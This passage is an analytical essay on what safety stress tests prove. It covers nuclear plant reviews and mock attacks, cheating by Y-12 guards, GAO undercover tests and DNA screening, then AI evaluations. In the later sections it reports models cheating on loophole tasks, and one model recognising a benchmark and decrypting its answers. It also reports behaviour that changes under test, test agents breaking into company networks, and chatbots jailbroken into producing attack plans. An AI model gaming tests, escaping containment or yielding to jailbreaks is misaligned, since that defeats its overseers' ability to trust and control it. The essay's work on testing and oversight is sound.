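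The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that practically every plant needed upgrades, hundreds in all, although the reviewers saw no sign that any plant failed to comply with the basis of its licence. National regulators found no technical reason to shut any plant. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. Ten reactors had no earthquake instruments on site. In many cases, operators still hadn't carried out measures that governments had agreed after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The Commission estimated that improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion in total.

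A plant can therefore satisfy its licence and still be badly exposed to a flood slightly higher than the one in its design basis. The stress tests were least thorough on this point. Only a few countries analysed increasingly higher water levels, as ENSREG had asked. Many argued, a few months after Fukushima, that a flood above the design level was too unlikely to need analysis. Nearly half the countries also made only general claims about how strong an earthquake their plants could survive. ENSREG thought the short timetable might explain some of the gaps.

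Critics wanted a wider review. In *Nuclear Stress Tests* (2012), Greenpeace objected that the tests ignored ageing and design faults, and questioned whether all the national regulators were independent enough. A separate group considered sabotage, but it looked at general methods rather than individual plants. The reviewers' mandate did not cover evacuation, although 111 EU reactors had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres.

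Some governments and regulators thought the Commission had been too harsh. AFP's *Nuclear safety upgrade needed 'nearly everywhere' in Europe* (2012) quotes a British spokesperson who said the tests had found no significant weaknesses in British plants. The article also reports that ten British plants lacked the devices that French plants used to prevent hydrogen explosions.

The narrow scope was probably necessary to get 17 countries through the process in a year. Peer review was the best feature of the process, because foreign specialists could question both an operator's reasoning and the national regulator's judgement of it. The countries also published their reports in English, so anyone could see which questions a regulator had avoided.

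### Force-on-force exercises

American nuclear plants also face mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. The attackers imitate the design basis threat, the attack that the government requires a plant to be able to defeat, whose details are secret. Power plants have to defend against sabotage, and two factories in Virginia and Tennessee that handle highly enriched uranium also have to prevent theft.

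The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how mock attacks worked in 2025. Inspectors first toured the site and played out attacks on a model of it. With advice from serving members of US special operations forces, they then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. During the exercise, the mock attackers tried to reach a "target set" and pretend to destroy it. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment or staff actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. Both sides used laser equipment instead of bullets, while a second force of guards protected the plant against real threats.

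The NRC began these mock attacks in 1991. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that each plant faced one about every eight years until the attacks of September 2001, and every three years after that. In 2005 Congress required at least one every three years at each plant.

In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at 17 power plants and one of the fuel factories. The guards' defence was effective in 30 exercises, ineffective in two and marginal in one, meaning the attackers destroyed part of a target set but not all of it. Since 2018 the defence has been ineffective in zero to two exercises a year.

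Guards who succeed 30 times out of 33 are probably competent, but the exercises don't measure their chances in a real attack. The guards knew when to expect the mock attackers, and real ones could arrive with more people or better weapons than the design basis threat allows. But the mock attackers followed plans written by inspectors who had toured the site, and real attackers would struggle to plan as well without inside help.

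Simulated armed attacks also reveal little about cybersecurity weaknesses, the most common problem. Cybersecurity inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025.

### The NRC hands over the exercises

The NRC is gradually giving up its role as the attacker. It cut the exercises it runs at each inspection from three to two in 2014, according to NRC background material, and to one in January 2026. In April the commissioners voted to let plants help write the scenarios. Under *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), once the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe a single exercise that the plant runs itself. It will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. These and other changes should let the NRC inspect security with about half the resources it used before, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*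 (2026).

There are reasonable arguments for the change. Jeremy Groom, who leads the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that plant operators know their buildings best and can make the scenarios more realistic. He also thinks the labels made people care too much about who had won. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a staff paper by the NRC's head of operations, explains that pauses and simulated weapons can also distort a result.

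The same paper warns that scenarios could vary in quality from plant to plant, and that people might doubt the independence of a test whose subject helps to design it. King had asked for two NRC-run exercises per inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack, but the commissioners kept the number at one. By law, the NRC must conduct these evaluations and limit any conflict of interest that could influence the results. Watching a plant test itself may not meet that requirement. Without the labels, the yearly report to Congress will no longer give outcomes, so the public will lose its main measure of how often the guards fail.

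In June the NRC (2026) proposed looser rules for the guards as well. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders. They would hold two tactical drills a year, down from four, and each guard would take part in a full exercise once every three years instead of every year. With the commission's approval, a plant could rely entirely on the police or other outside forces for its armed response. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues in the announcement (NRC, 2026) that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past.

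Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says in its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposed changes are simply meant to save reactor owners money. He expects police officers to arrive later than on-site guards and to be less well trained for a terrorist attack. He also objects that plants could choose a weaker goal, under which guards would have to prevent a radiation release above a set dose but not severe damage to the reactor.

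Well-trained guards may not need four drills a year. But if they practise less, the NRC has more reason to run its own demanding test to find out whether their skills have declined.

### Two failures at Y-12

The Department of Energy's Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons. The department tests its own guards, and in June 2003 mock attackers staged four assaults at Y-12. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose at least two, but the guards won all four. The site's manager became suspicious, and the department's inspector general investigated.

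The inspector general reported in January 2004 that two members of the guard force had seen the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the test, which made the results unreliable. Current and former guards also described cheating going back to the mid-1980s. Guards had learned in advance which building and which wall the attackers would choose, and some had disabled the sensors that detected laser hits, for example by putting the batteries in backwards.

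A leak like this can make a successful test worthless. Suppose that a strong guard force wins 90% of honest exercises and a weak one wins 30%. A win then multiplies the odds that the force is strong by

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

If the guards have seen the scenario, a weak force might win 90% of the time, as often as a strong one. The ratio then falls to 0.9/0.9 = 1, and a win provides no evidence about whether the force is weak or strong. The inspector general's case began only because somebody had used simulations to predict the result beforehand. Without them, the guards' four wins out of four would have looked like good news.

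In 2004 the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut, the company that supplied Y-12's guards, to provide the mock attackers for commercial power plants. Wackenhut also guarded about half of those plants, so it had a commercial interest in many of the defenders winning.

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, put Y-12's security to an unplanned test. They cut through the fences and reached the building that holds the uranium, where they splashed blood on the wall, painted slogans on it and struck it with a hammer. A camera that should have shown them had been broken for about six months. Guards had grown used to false alarms, and those inside the building mistook the hammering for maintenance work.

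The inspector general found failures in equipment, communication and the response to alarms. Federal officials had relied heavily on the contractors' assurances about security, an approach one official described as "eyes on, hands off". A month after the break-in, during an official review, a federal inspector found a copy of an upcoming test of the guards' security knowledge, with the answers, in a patrol car.

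The break-in shows how the site worked on an ordinary night. A mock attack is a weaker test of this, because guards who are expecting one don't mistake it for maintenance, and managers have every reason to fix the cameras beforehand. The activists had no weapons and did not get into the building, so the break-in doesn't show that thieves could have taken the uranium.

### Undercover licence applications

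The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, has tested controls on radioactive material by submitting false licence applications. Unlike a surprise mock attack on armed guards, a false application puts nobody at risk. Many industrial gauges contain small radioactive sources, and someone who collected enough of them could build a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

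In its 2007 test, GAO invented two companies and applied for one licence from the NRC and another from the state of Maryland. The NRC granted its licence within 28 days without visiting the company, which had no real premises. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them 45 gauges. The investigators withdrew the Maryland application after learning that state officials would inspect the site.

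By 2016 the rules required closer checks on unfamiliar applicants, and GAO rented premises to make its companies look real. It applied to three regulators. Two refused, but an official from the third visited the empty premises and still granted the licence. The investigators used the genuine licence to arrange one purchase and an altered copy to arrange another. Together the two orders would have amounted to a more dangerous quantity than the licence allowed.

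In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) bypassed the regulators and sent forged licences to two sellers of radioactive material. Both accepted the forgeries, took payment and shipped the material. GAO's investigators refused the packages on arrival and had them safely returned.

GAO succeeded in one of two attempts, then one of three, then two of two. Seven attempts are too few to estimate how often a real criminal would succeed, and the investigators chose them to probe suspected weaknesses, but even one success proves that there is a gap. The failures were useful too, since Maryland's plan to visit was enough to end one attempt. A paper licence worked on every seller the investigators asked because nobody called the regulator to check it.

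### Ordering dangerous DNA

American laboratories that hold select agents must rehearse their security and emergency plans every year, but they run the drills themselves. The law requires mock attacks on nuclear power plants but not on laboratories. Someone who wants a dangerous virus may not need to break into a laboratory, because companies make DNA to order. A customer submits a genetic sequence and receives the DNA by post. Most large companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

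In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a test of these checks in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening*. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 companies. They disguised the orders, and 36 of the companies shipped the fragments, which were harmless by themselves.

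The test was realistic because it covered the whole buying process, including staff's decisions about whether a customer looks genuine. But the orders were for a real biosecurity organisation, and some sellers might have been more suspicious of an unknown buyer. That organisation did no laboratory work, though, which a seller could have discovered by asking what it wanted the DNA for. Esvelt had helped found a group that offers its own screening system, so he had an interest in showing that existing systems were weak. That interest doesn't change how many parcels arrived.

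A second group tested only the screening software. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft and companies that make or screen DNA, published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, aiming to change each protein's sequence while keeping its function. When they ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs, the programs recognised the natural versions well but missed many of the redesigned ones.

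The researchers kept the weakness confidential for months while software makers worked on repairs. After the repairs, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so the figure depends on computer predictions of which ones would be harmful.

Esvelt and his colleagues placed relatively few orders, but they could show that the parcels arrived. The Microsoft-led team tried tens of thousands of sequences without learning what a salesperson would do with a flagged order. Even with the repaired software, a company could still ship the DNA if its staff ignored the warning or accepted a poor explanation.

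### Getting the weaknesses repaired

People who test an organisation's safety often lack the power to make it fix the problems they expose. The European Commission has no authority to order repairs at a nuclear plant, so the upgrades it listed in 2012 depended on national governments. ENSREG agreed an action plan that July, but safety work prompted by Three Mile Island and Chernobyl was still unfinished, which gave reason to doubt that every government would act quickly.

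GAO can only make recommendations. In 2016 it urged the NRC to require sellers to confirm licences for these smaller quantities with a regulator, as they already had to for larger ones. Six years later, when the forged licences worked, the NRC still had no such rule in force. GAO's reports were public and hard to dispute, but the NRC could decide how quickly to respond.

The NRC has power over the plants it tests and can order one to shut down. When an exercise exposes a serious weakness, the plant has to put temporary protections in place while it works on a permanent repair. The NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping real attackers, so the public can't check whether the repair was adequate.

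DNA companies fixed their screening software without waiting for a regulator, and much faster than anyone could rebuild a power plant. Many companies rely on the same few programs, so one update can protect much of the industry, but until it arrives they also share the same flaw.

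## What can stress tests of AI systems prove?

People test different parts of an AI system, as they do with the DNA sellers. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program. Some check whether its refusals hold when a user works hard to get around them. In others, testers observe whether a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, for example by tampering with the marking of its own work. Testers can also attack the computers around the model to see whether a thief could break in or an AI agent could escape.

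A good result on one kind of stress test is weak evidence about the others. In the week of 13 July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals, which held against every attack. The same week, agents from an OpenAI test were breaking into OpenAI's own research network. That test used GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public protections, among other models.

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI security, launched a public tracker in December that covers abilities, refusals and behaviour separately. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in material it was reading, following them 2.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of the tasks that offered a loophole, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The tracker doesn't cover the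 developers' own computers, which outsiders can't lawfully attack without permission.

### The covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 GAO, whose investigators had earlier posed as buyers of radioactive material, tested four chatbots. It chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because they were widely used, and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing with mass casualties and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. MeriTalk (2026) reports that all four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests or removing information. The investigators overcame it and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

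The investigators built plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and checked them with experts and site visits. GAO called the plans "largely viable" when it released its report on 18 November. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions mistakes in the plans, including misplaced roads on one map and high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which platform produced which plan.

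Unlike mock attacks on nuclear plants, GAO's tests were unannounced, so GAO could see how the developers reacted as well as what the models wrote. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one developer suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake.

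Anthropic made the best of the companies' objections, which was that GAO had not compared the chatbots with an ordinary internet search and so could not tell how much the AI had helped. GAO agreed that the comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work. GAO also accepted that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or rank the platforms.

The small sample matters less because the result was bad. If investigators like these succeeded on a fraction *p* of platforms, they would succeed on four out of four with probability *p*⁴, which is below 5% when *p* is less than about 0.47. Four successes therefore suggest that such investigators would succeed about half the time or more, if the four platforms are typical. Four failures would not have been reassuring, because they would have been compatible with a success rate of up to about 53%.

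FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. OpenAI also replayed the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more. By OpenAI's count, about 99% of the original responses were acceptable, but GAO still says that ChatGPT gave it information it could have used in an attack. An average refusal rate is the wrong measure when a patient user can keep the few helpful answers and ignore the rest. The replay was also an easy test, because a user who was refused would have tried a different request.

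SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it does not moderate all accounts the same way and that the paid American accounts GAO used have a lower risk profile. That may be true of most subscribers, but a terrorist can also buy a subscription.

### A scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers find many of them, and companies need a way to decide which to fix first. In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published a draft scale for ranking them. The scale covers only cyberattacks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and has asked people not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

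The scale gives a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

- Capability gain is what the attacker can now do that other available tools don't offer. A 3 means the model works about as well as it would with no safeguards.
- Capability scope is how many kinds of attack the technique unlocks.
- Ease of deployment is how little skill and attention the technique needs in use.
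- Ease of discovery ranges from techniques that need a great deal of money or special access to ones that anybody can look up.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how much the others can change that rating. So a jailbreak that gives an attacker no new capability is rated near the low end, however easy it is.

This answers Anthropic's complaint about GAO, because the score includes a comparison with other tools. Anthropic had published its own early draft of a severity scale in the summer. A shared scale could also settle some arguments. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the developers, complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and set their own timetables for repairs.

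The weakness is that the baseline moves. If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models offer attackers less that is new, so those jailbreaks score lower. Each rating then looks better even though the public is in more danger. The scores are fine for deciding what to repair, but they measure danger less well than the Department of Energy's nuclear categories, which rest on a fixed dose of radiation.

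### Which attackers to plan for

Refusals only matter while the developer controls the model. A thief who copies the weights can retrain the model to drop its refusals, and nobody will be monitoring the conversations. AI companies, unlike nuclear plants, have no official list of attackers they must be able to defeat. The closest equivalent is a set of five security levels from RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which defined each level by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

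| Level | Attackers a system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups with good resources, and the company's own disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The top priorities of the most capable states |

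RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts largely agreed about what weak attackers could do but disagreed much more about what states could do. Several with national security backgrounds said most of the state operations they knew of had never become public, so a company that bases its security plans on published incidents will underestimate the threat.

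The levels also set out how hard a company should test itself. Outside reviews become compulsory at SL2. At SL3 the company hires an elite outside red team to attack the system and find its weaknesses. It gives the team substantial funding and access to its designs and code, and has them act as a malicious employee. This is stricter than a nuclear mock attack in one respect, because inspectors plan mock attacks around a limited threat. But nobody can hire a red team with the resources of a major intelligence agency. A company that claims SL5 would have to infer that it meets that level from tests by weaker attackers, much as Sandia's engineers would have had to extrapolate if their pumps had stopped at half the pressure they needed.

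In July 2026, RAND extended its security levels to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 ways to lose them. Model weights fill terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded servers, but a researcher can give away a technique in a short conversation, so the main protection is to limit how many people know all of it. At the top two levels, this could mean isolated buildings, government-style vetting and travel restrictions, and some of these measures may need the government's help. A red team can test the physical security of such a building but will learn little about whether its staff reveal techniques in conversations elsewhere, such as at a conference.

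Neither set of levels covers a model that attacks from inside. RAND was concerned with theft, and the agents in July already had accounts on the network they broke out of. A company therefore has to add its own models to the list of attackers, at whatever skill level they have reached.

### What a clean result is worth

The 3/*n* rule that limits what engineers can learn from testing a generator applies to AI too, and its derivation shows what it assumes. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone attacks it, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it survives *n* attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5%:

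e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an AI system completes a thousand trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. An AI company can run that many, but the result is meaningful only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

FAR.AI's tests show what can go wrong. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million different attacks. They tried 1,000 of these, chosen at random, on four leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as biology or hacking. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini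 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

By the rule above, at most about 0.3% of the pool would work on the two models that held. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, and an attacker needs only one. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the result is "not a certificate of safety" and instead estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by this method would cost about $58 for Grok and probably more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. Reporting a clean result as a cost is more useful because readers can compare it with an attacker's budget. A state could easily afford $14,000, though that cost would deter a casual attacker.

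### Attackers who choose, and models that change

Real attackers don't choose their methods at random. Timm and colleagues also had experts assemble 500 attacks from the same building blocks as the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the experts' attacks. For Grok 4.5, the figures were 6.3% and 77%. The failure rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a bound from random trials doesn't apply to skilled attackers.

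Even the experts did not tailor their attacks to a particular model, and the study excluded methods that adjust an attack after each reply. An attacker who uses such methods breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. Each failure helps with the next attempt, so the 30,000th may be far more dangerous than the first.

The trials also have to be run on the system that people will use. Experts found ten biological jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose. Relying on the old results would have meant overestimating the number of jailbreaks in biology and underestimating it in some other areas. OpenAI learned from its more persistent models that the same applies to sandboxes. The count of clean trials therefore has to restart with each new version and, strictly, with each new tool or filter.

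Repeating tests can make *n* look larger than it is. Gray Swan's cheating test has 25 scenarios. A developer could run each one 1,200 times and report 30,000 trials, but *n* would still be 25 for estimating how often the model cheats in new situations. A perfect score would be consistent with the model cheating in about 12% of them.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a harder problem than any of these, and researchers began to measure it in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one record from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83%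 of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%. The models did better on tasks that involved acting as an agent, where misbehaviour would do the most harm.

That study asked models directly whether they were being tested, but models also bring this up unprompted. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model said in about 13% of the transcripts that it seemed to be in a test. In February 2026, Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which made such remarks so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. A month later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, stuck on two of the 1,266 questions in a test of web research, had guessed that it was being tested, worked out which test, and found and decrypted the answers.

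These figures aren't comparable with one another, and they count only what a model reveals. A model can recognise a test without writing so.

There is evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo cut a model's scheming to under 1%, but they also found that it acted covertly less often when it believed it was being tested than when it didn't. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of a test, the model behaved worse in some cases.

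The effect on the statistics is easy to work out. Suppose a model always behaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 3,000 say anything about its behaviour the rest of the time, so the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. More generally, if it recognises a fraction *a* of the tests, the bound becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *a*))

As *a* approaches 1, the bound becomes useless no matter how many trials the tester runs. The tester also doesn't know *a*, and a model hiding its awareness would make *a* look small.

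AI evaluators face the same problem as the inspector general at Y-12, where guards had seen the scenario before the mock attack. Their problem is worse in one way, because the people running a mock attack can keep the plans secret from the guards, while a model has to read the scenario to take part.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better, and a tester who assumes it will could be badly wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so largely because they knew a scorer was judging them.

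### Surprise and realism

A security exercise can surprise guards without being realistic, as when it is unannounced but uses laser guns. It can also be realistic but held on a date the guards already know. An AI model usually gets no advance warning of a test, so it can detect one only from the material in front of it. Whether a test surprises a model therefore depends on how realistic the test is.

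An unannounced test can still surprise a model's developer. The White House's voluntary scheme asks companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, Semafor's *View* reports, so they know roughly when the government will test them. Keeping the questions secret at least makes it harder to train a model on the answers. GAO gave no notice of its tests, which is possible only for a product already on sale.

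Testers can measure how realistic their tests are by mixing them with records of real work, as Needham and colleagues did, and checking whether a model can tell the two apart. A score near 50% would suggest that the tests are realistic, provided the model was trying. Testers could get some protection against a model that deliberately scored badly by having a different model do the sorting, or by looking inside the first model for signs that it recognised the tests. A developer that publishes a rate of misbehaviour should publish this score beside it.

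Testers could improve the score by building tests from real tasks, with the customers' permission. This works for ordinary faults, such as a model claiming to have run a program when it hasn't. It works less well for the behaviour people fear most, such as a model copying its own weights unnoticed. Models rarely get the chance to do that in their daily work, so a test that offers one looks suspicious however carefully written. Testers could instead plant small temptations in genuine work and watch for rare failures, which is closer to finding out what happens at Y-12 on an ordinary night. But the temptations would have to be harmless, and a model that behaves well when the stakes are small may not do so when they are large.

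These problems affect tests of the safeguards around a model less, because the tester can openly tell the model to attack them. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually attack the company's own containment. Any hole a model finds is real, even if it knows it is taking part in a test. If it finds none, there may still be holes, because the model may not have tried its hardest.

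## Can a safety test cause the accident it is meant to prevent?

The harder a test pushes a system, the more damage it can do if something goes wrong. The worst nuclear power accident happened during a test of a safety feature. Virologists have argued since 2011 about experiments that make viruses more dangerous to prepare for such viruses. In 2026, several AI companies found that tests of their models' hacking skills had turned into real break-ins.

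### Chernobyl

If a nuclear plant loses its electricity supply, the pumps that push water through the core need another source of power until the diesel generators start. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, the designers planned to draw this power from the plant's turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* explains that the test of April 1986 was meant to show whether the slowing turbine could produce enough. The test was sensible and overdue. Reactor 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without it, although a 1982 trial on the neighbouring reactor had shown that the power faded too soon.

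Staff began lowering the reactor's power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required, but the controller of Kiev's electricity grid then asked them to postpone the test. The reactor ran at about half power for another nine hours with its emergency cooling disconnected. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's safety advisers revised their first account, concludes that the disconnection did not affect the accident but showed how lightly the staff took the reactor's protections.

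The delay and the reductions in power also let xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction, build up in the core. Shortly after midnight, while operators were switching between control systems, the reactor's heat output fell to 30 megawatts, when the test required 700. Even with nearly all the control rods pulled out of the core, the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power, but they decided to run the test anyway.

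No rule forbade such a low power, though the advisers think one should have. At Chernobyl, steam bubbles in the cooling water strengthened the chain reaction, whereas in most reactors they weaken it. At low power this effect dominated, so more power made more steam, which raised the power further. Removing control rods increased the danger. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and a calculation after the accident put the number at eight. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. They also thought the limit was there to keep the power evenly spread.

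Staff had also blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers believed this signal would have saved the reactor. By 1992 they thought it might only have destroyed the reactor sooner, because the shutdown system was itself dangerous. Each control rod had a length of graphite beneath it. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because water absorbs neutrons, the emergency shutdown briefly strengthened the reaction there.

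Engineers had discovered this flaw at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told other plants about it and said there would be limits on how far staff could raise the rods, but nobody imposed any. The operators at Chernobyl did not know that their test could make the reactor explode, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. on 26 April. As the turbine slowed, so did four of the eight main pumps, and more of the water turned to steam. Thirty-six seconds later the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but after nine seconds the instruments were registering burst fuel channels, and the reactor blew apart. The advisers doubt anyone will ever know for certain what started the power surge, but they think the rods were probably decisive.

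Soviet officials at first blamed the operators almost entirely. The advisers still criticised them in 1992, above all for changing the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power. But a Soviet commission that re-examined the accident found that the plant had made an earlier mistake by treating the test as purely electrical, about a turbine and some pumps. The rules of the time did not require the reactor's designers or the regulator to approve it, so the people most likely to know what the reactor would do were never asked.

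### Rules for experiments on reactors

The IAEA's advisers concluded that staff who can't carry out a test as planned should stop and evaluate any change through a process prepared in advance. The agency's current requirements for nuclear plants go further. A test that the normal procedures don't cover needs its own safety review and a special procedure approved under national rules.

American regulations, whose basic form predates Chernobyl, require a nuclear plant's operator to justify an unusual test in writing. The operator may proceed without the regulator's approval only if the test would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, and could not create a type of accident missing from the plant's safety analysis. Otherwise the operator needs a licence amendment. The Chernobyl test would have failed the second condition, because nobody had analysed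 the reactor at 200 megawatts with almost all its control rods out.

The Soviet Union also told the IAEA that it had introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection on reactors of this type, so that one person could no longer do it alone.

### Making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them

At Chernobyl the hazard was there before the test. In the most disputed kind of gain-of-function research, the experiment creates it.

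In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals most often used in place of people in flu research. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then accepted revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year.

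In October 2014, a few months after the CDC's mistake with live anthrax, the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review such proposals one at a time. The panel saw only a handful of projects, and the agencies that wanted to fund the work decided which projects to send to the panel.

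A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump replaced it with an executive order the day before. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) warns that unrestricted research of this kind could cause widespread deaths, and accuses the previous administration of overseeing it too loosely. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such research (*Implementation Update*). In June it suspended existing projects and ended some foreign ones. The White House then missed its own deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

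In July, the United States Government (2026) released the permanent policy, which bans federal funding for research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism easier to spread or harder to treat, if the result could also seriously harm society. Projects that only might have such an outcome go to a new independent board. The earlier panel could approve a dangerous experiment if it seemed worthwhile, but the new board must make sure a project stays outside the ban. This difference is less clear in practice because, according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Reviewers may therefore still argue about benefits when they decide whether the ban applies to a project.

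The lead scientist must keep checking whether the project has become the kind of work the rules cover. If the results suggest that it may have, the scientist must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report this, both the scientist and the institution can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work isn't covered.

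Little of this is in place yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps every flagged project paused until the board and detailed guidance exist. The government had 90 days to set up the board and 120 to write the guidance, but neither seems to have appeared by early December. The research remains under a suspension that began in 2025.

### What each side counts as a benefit

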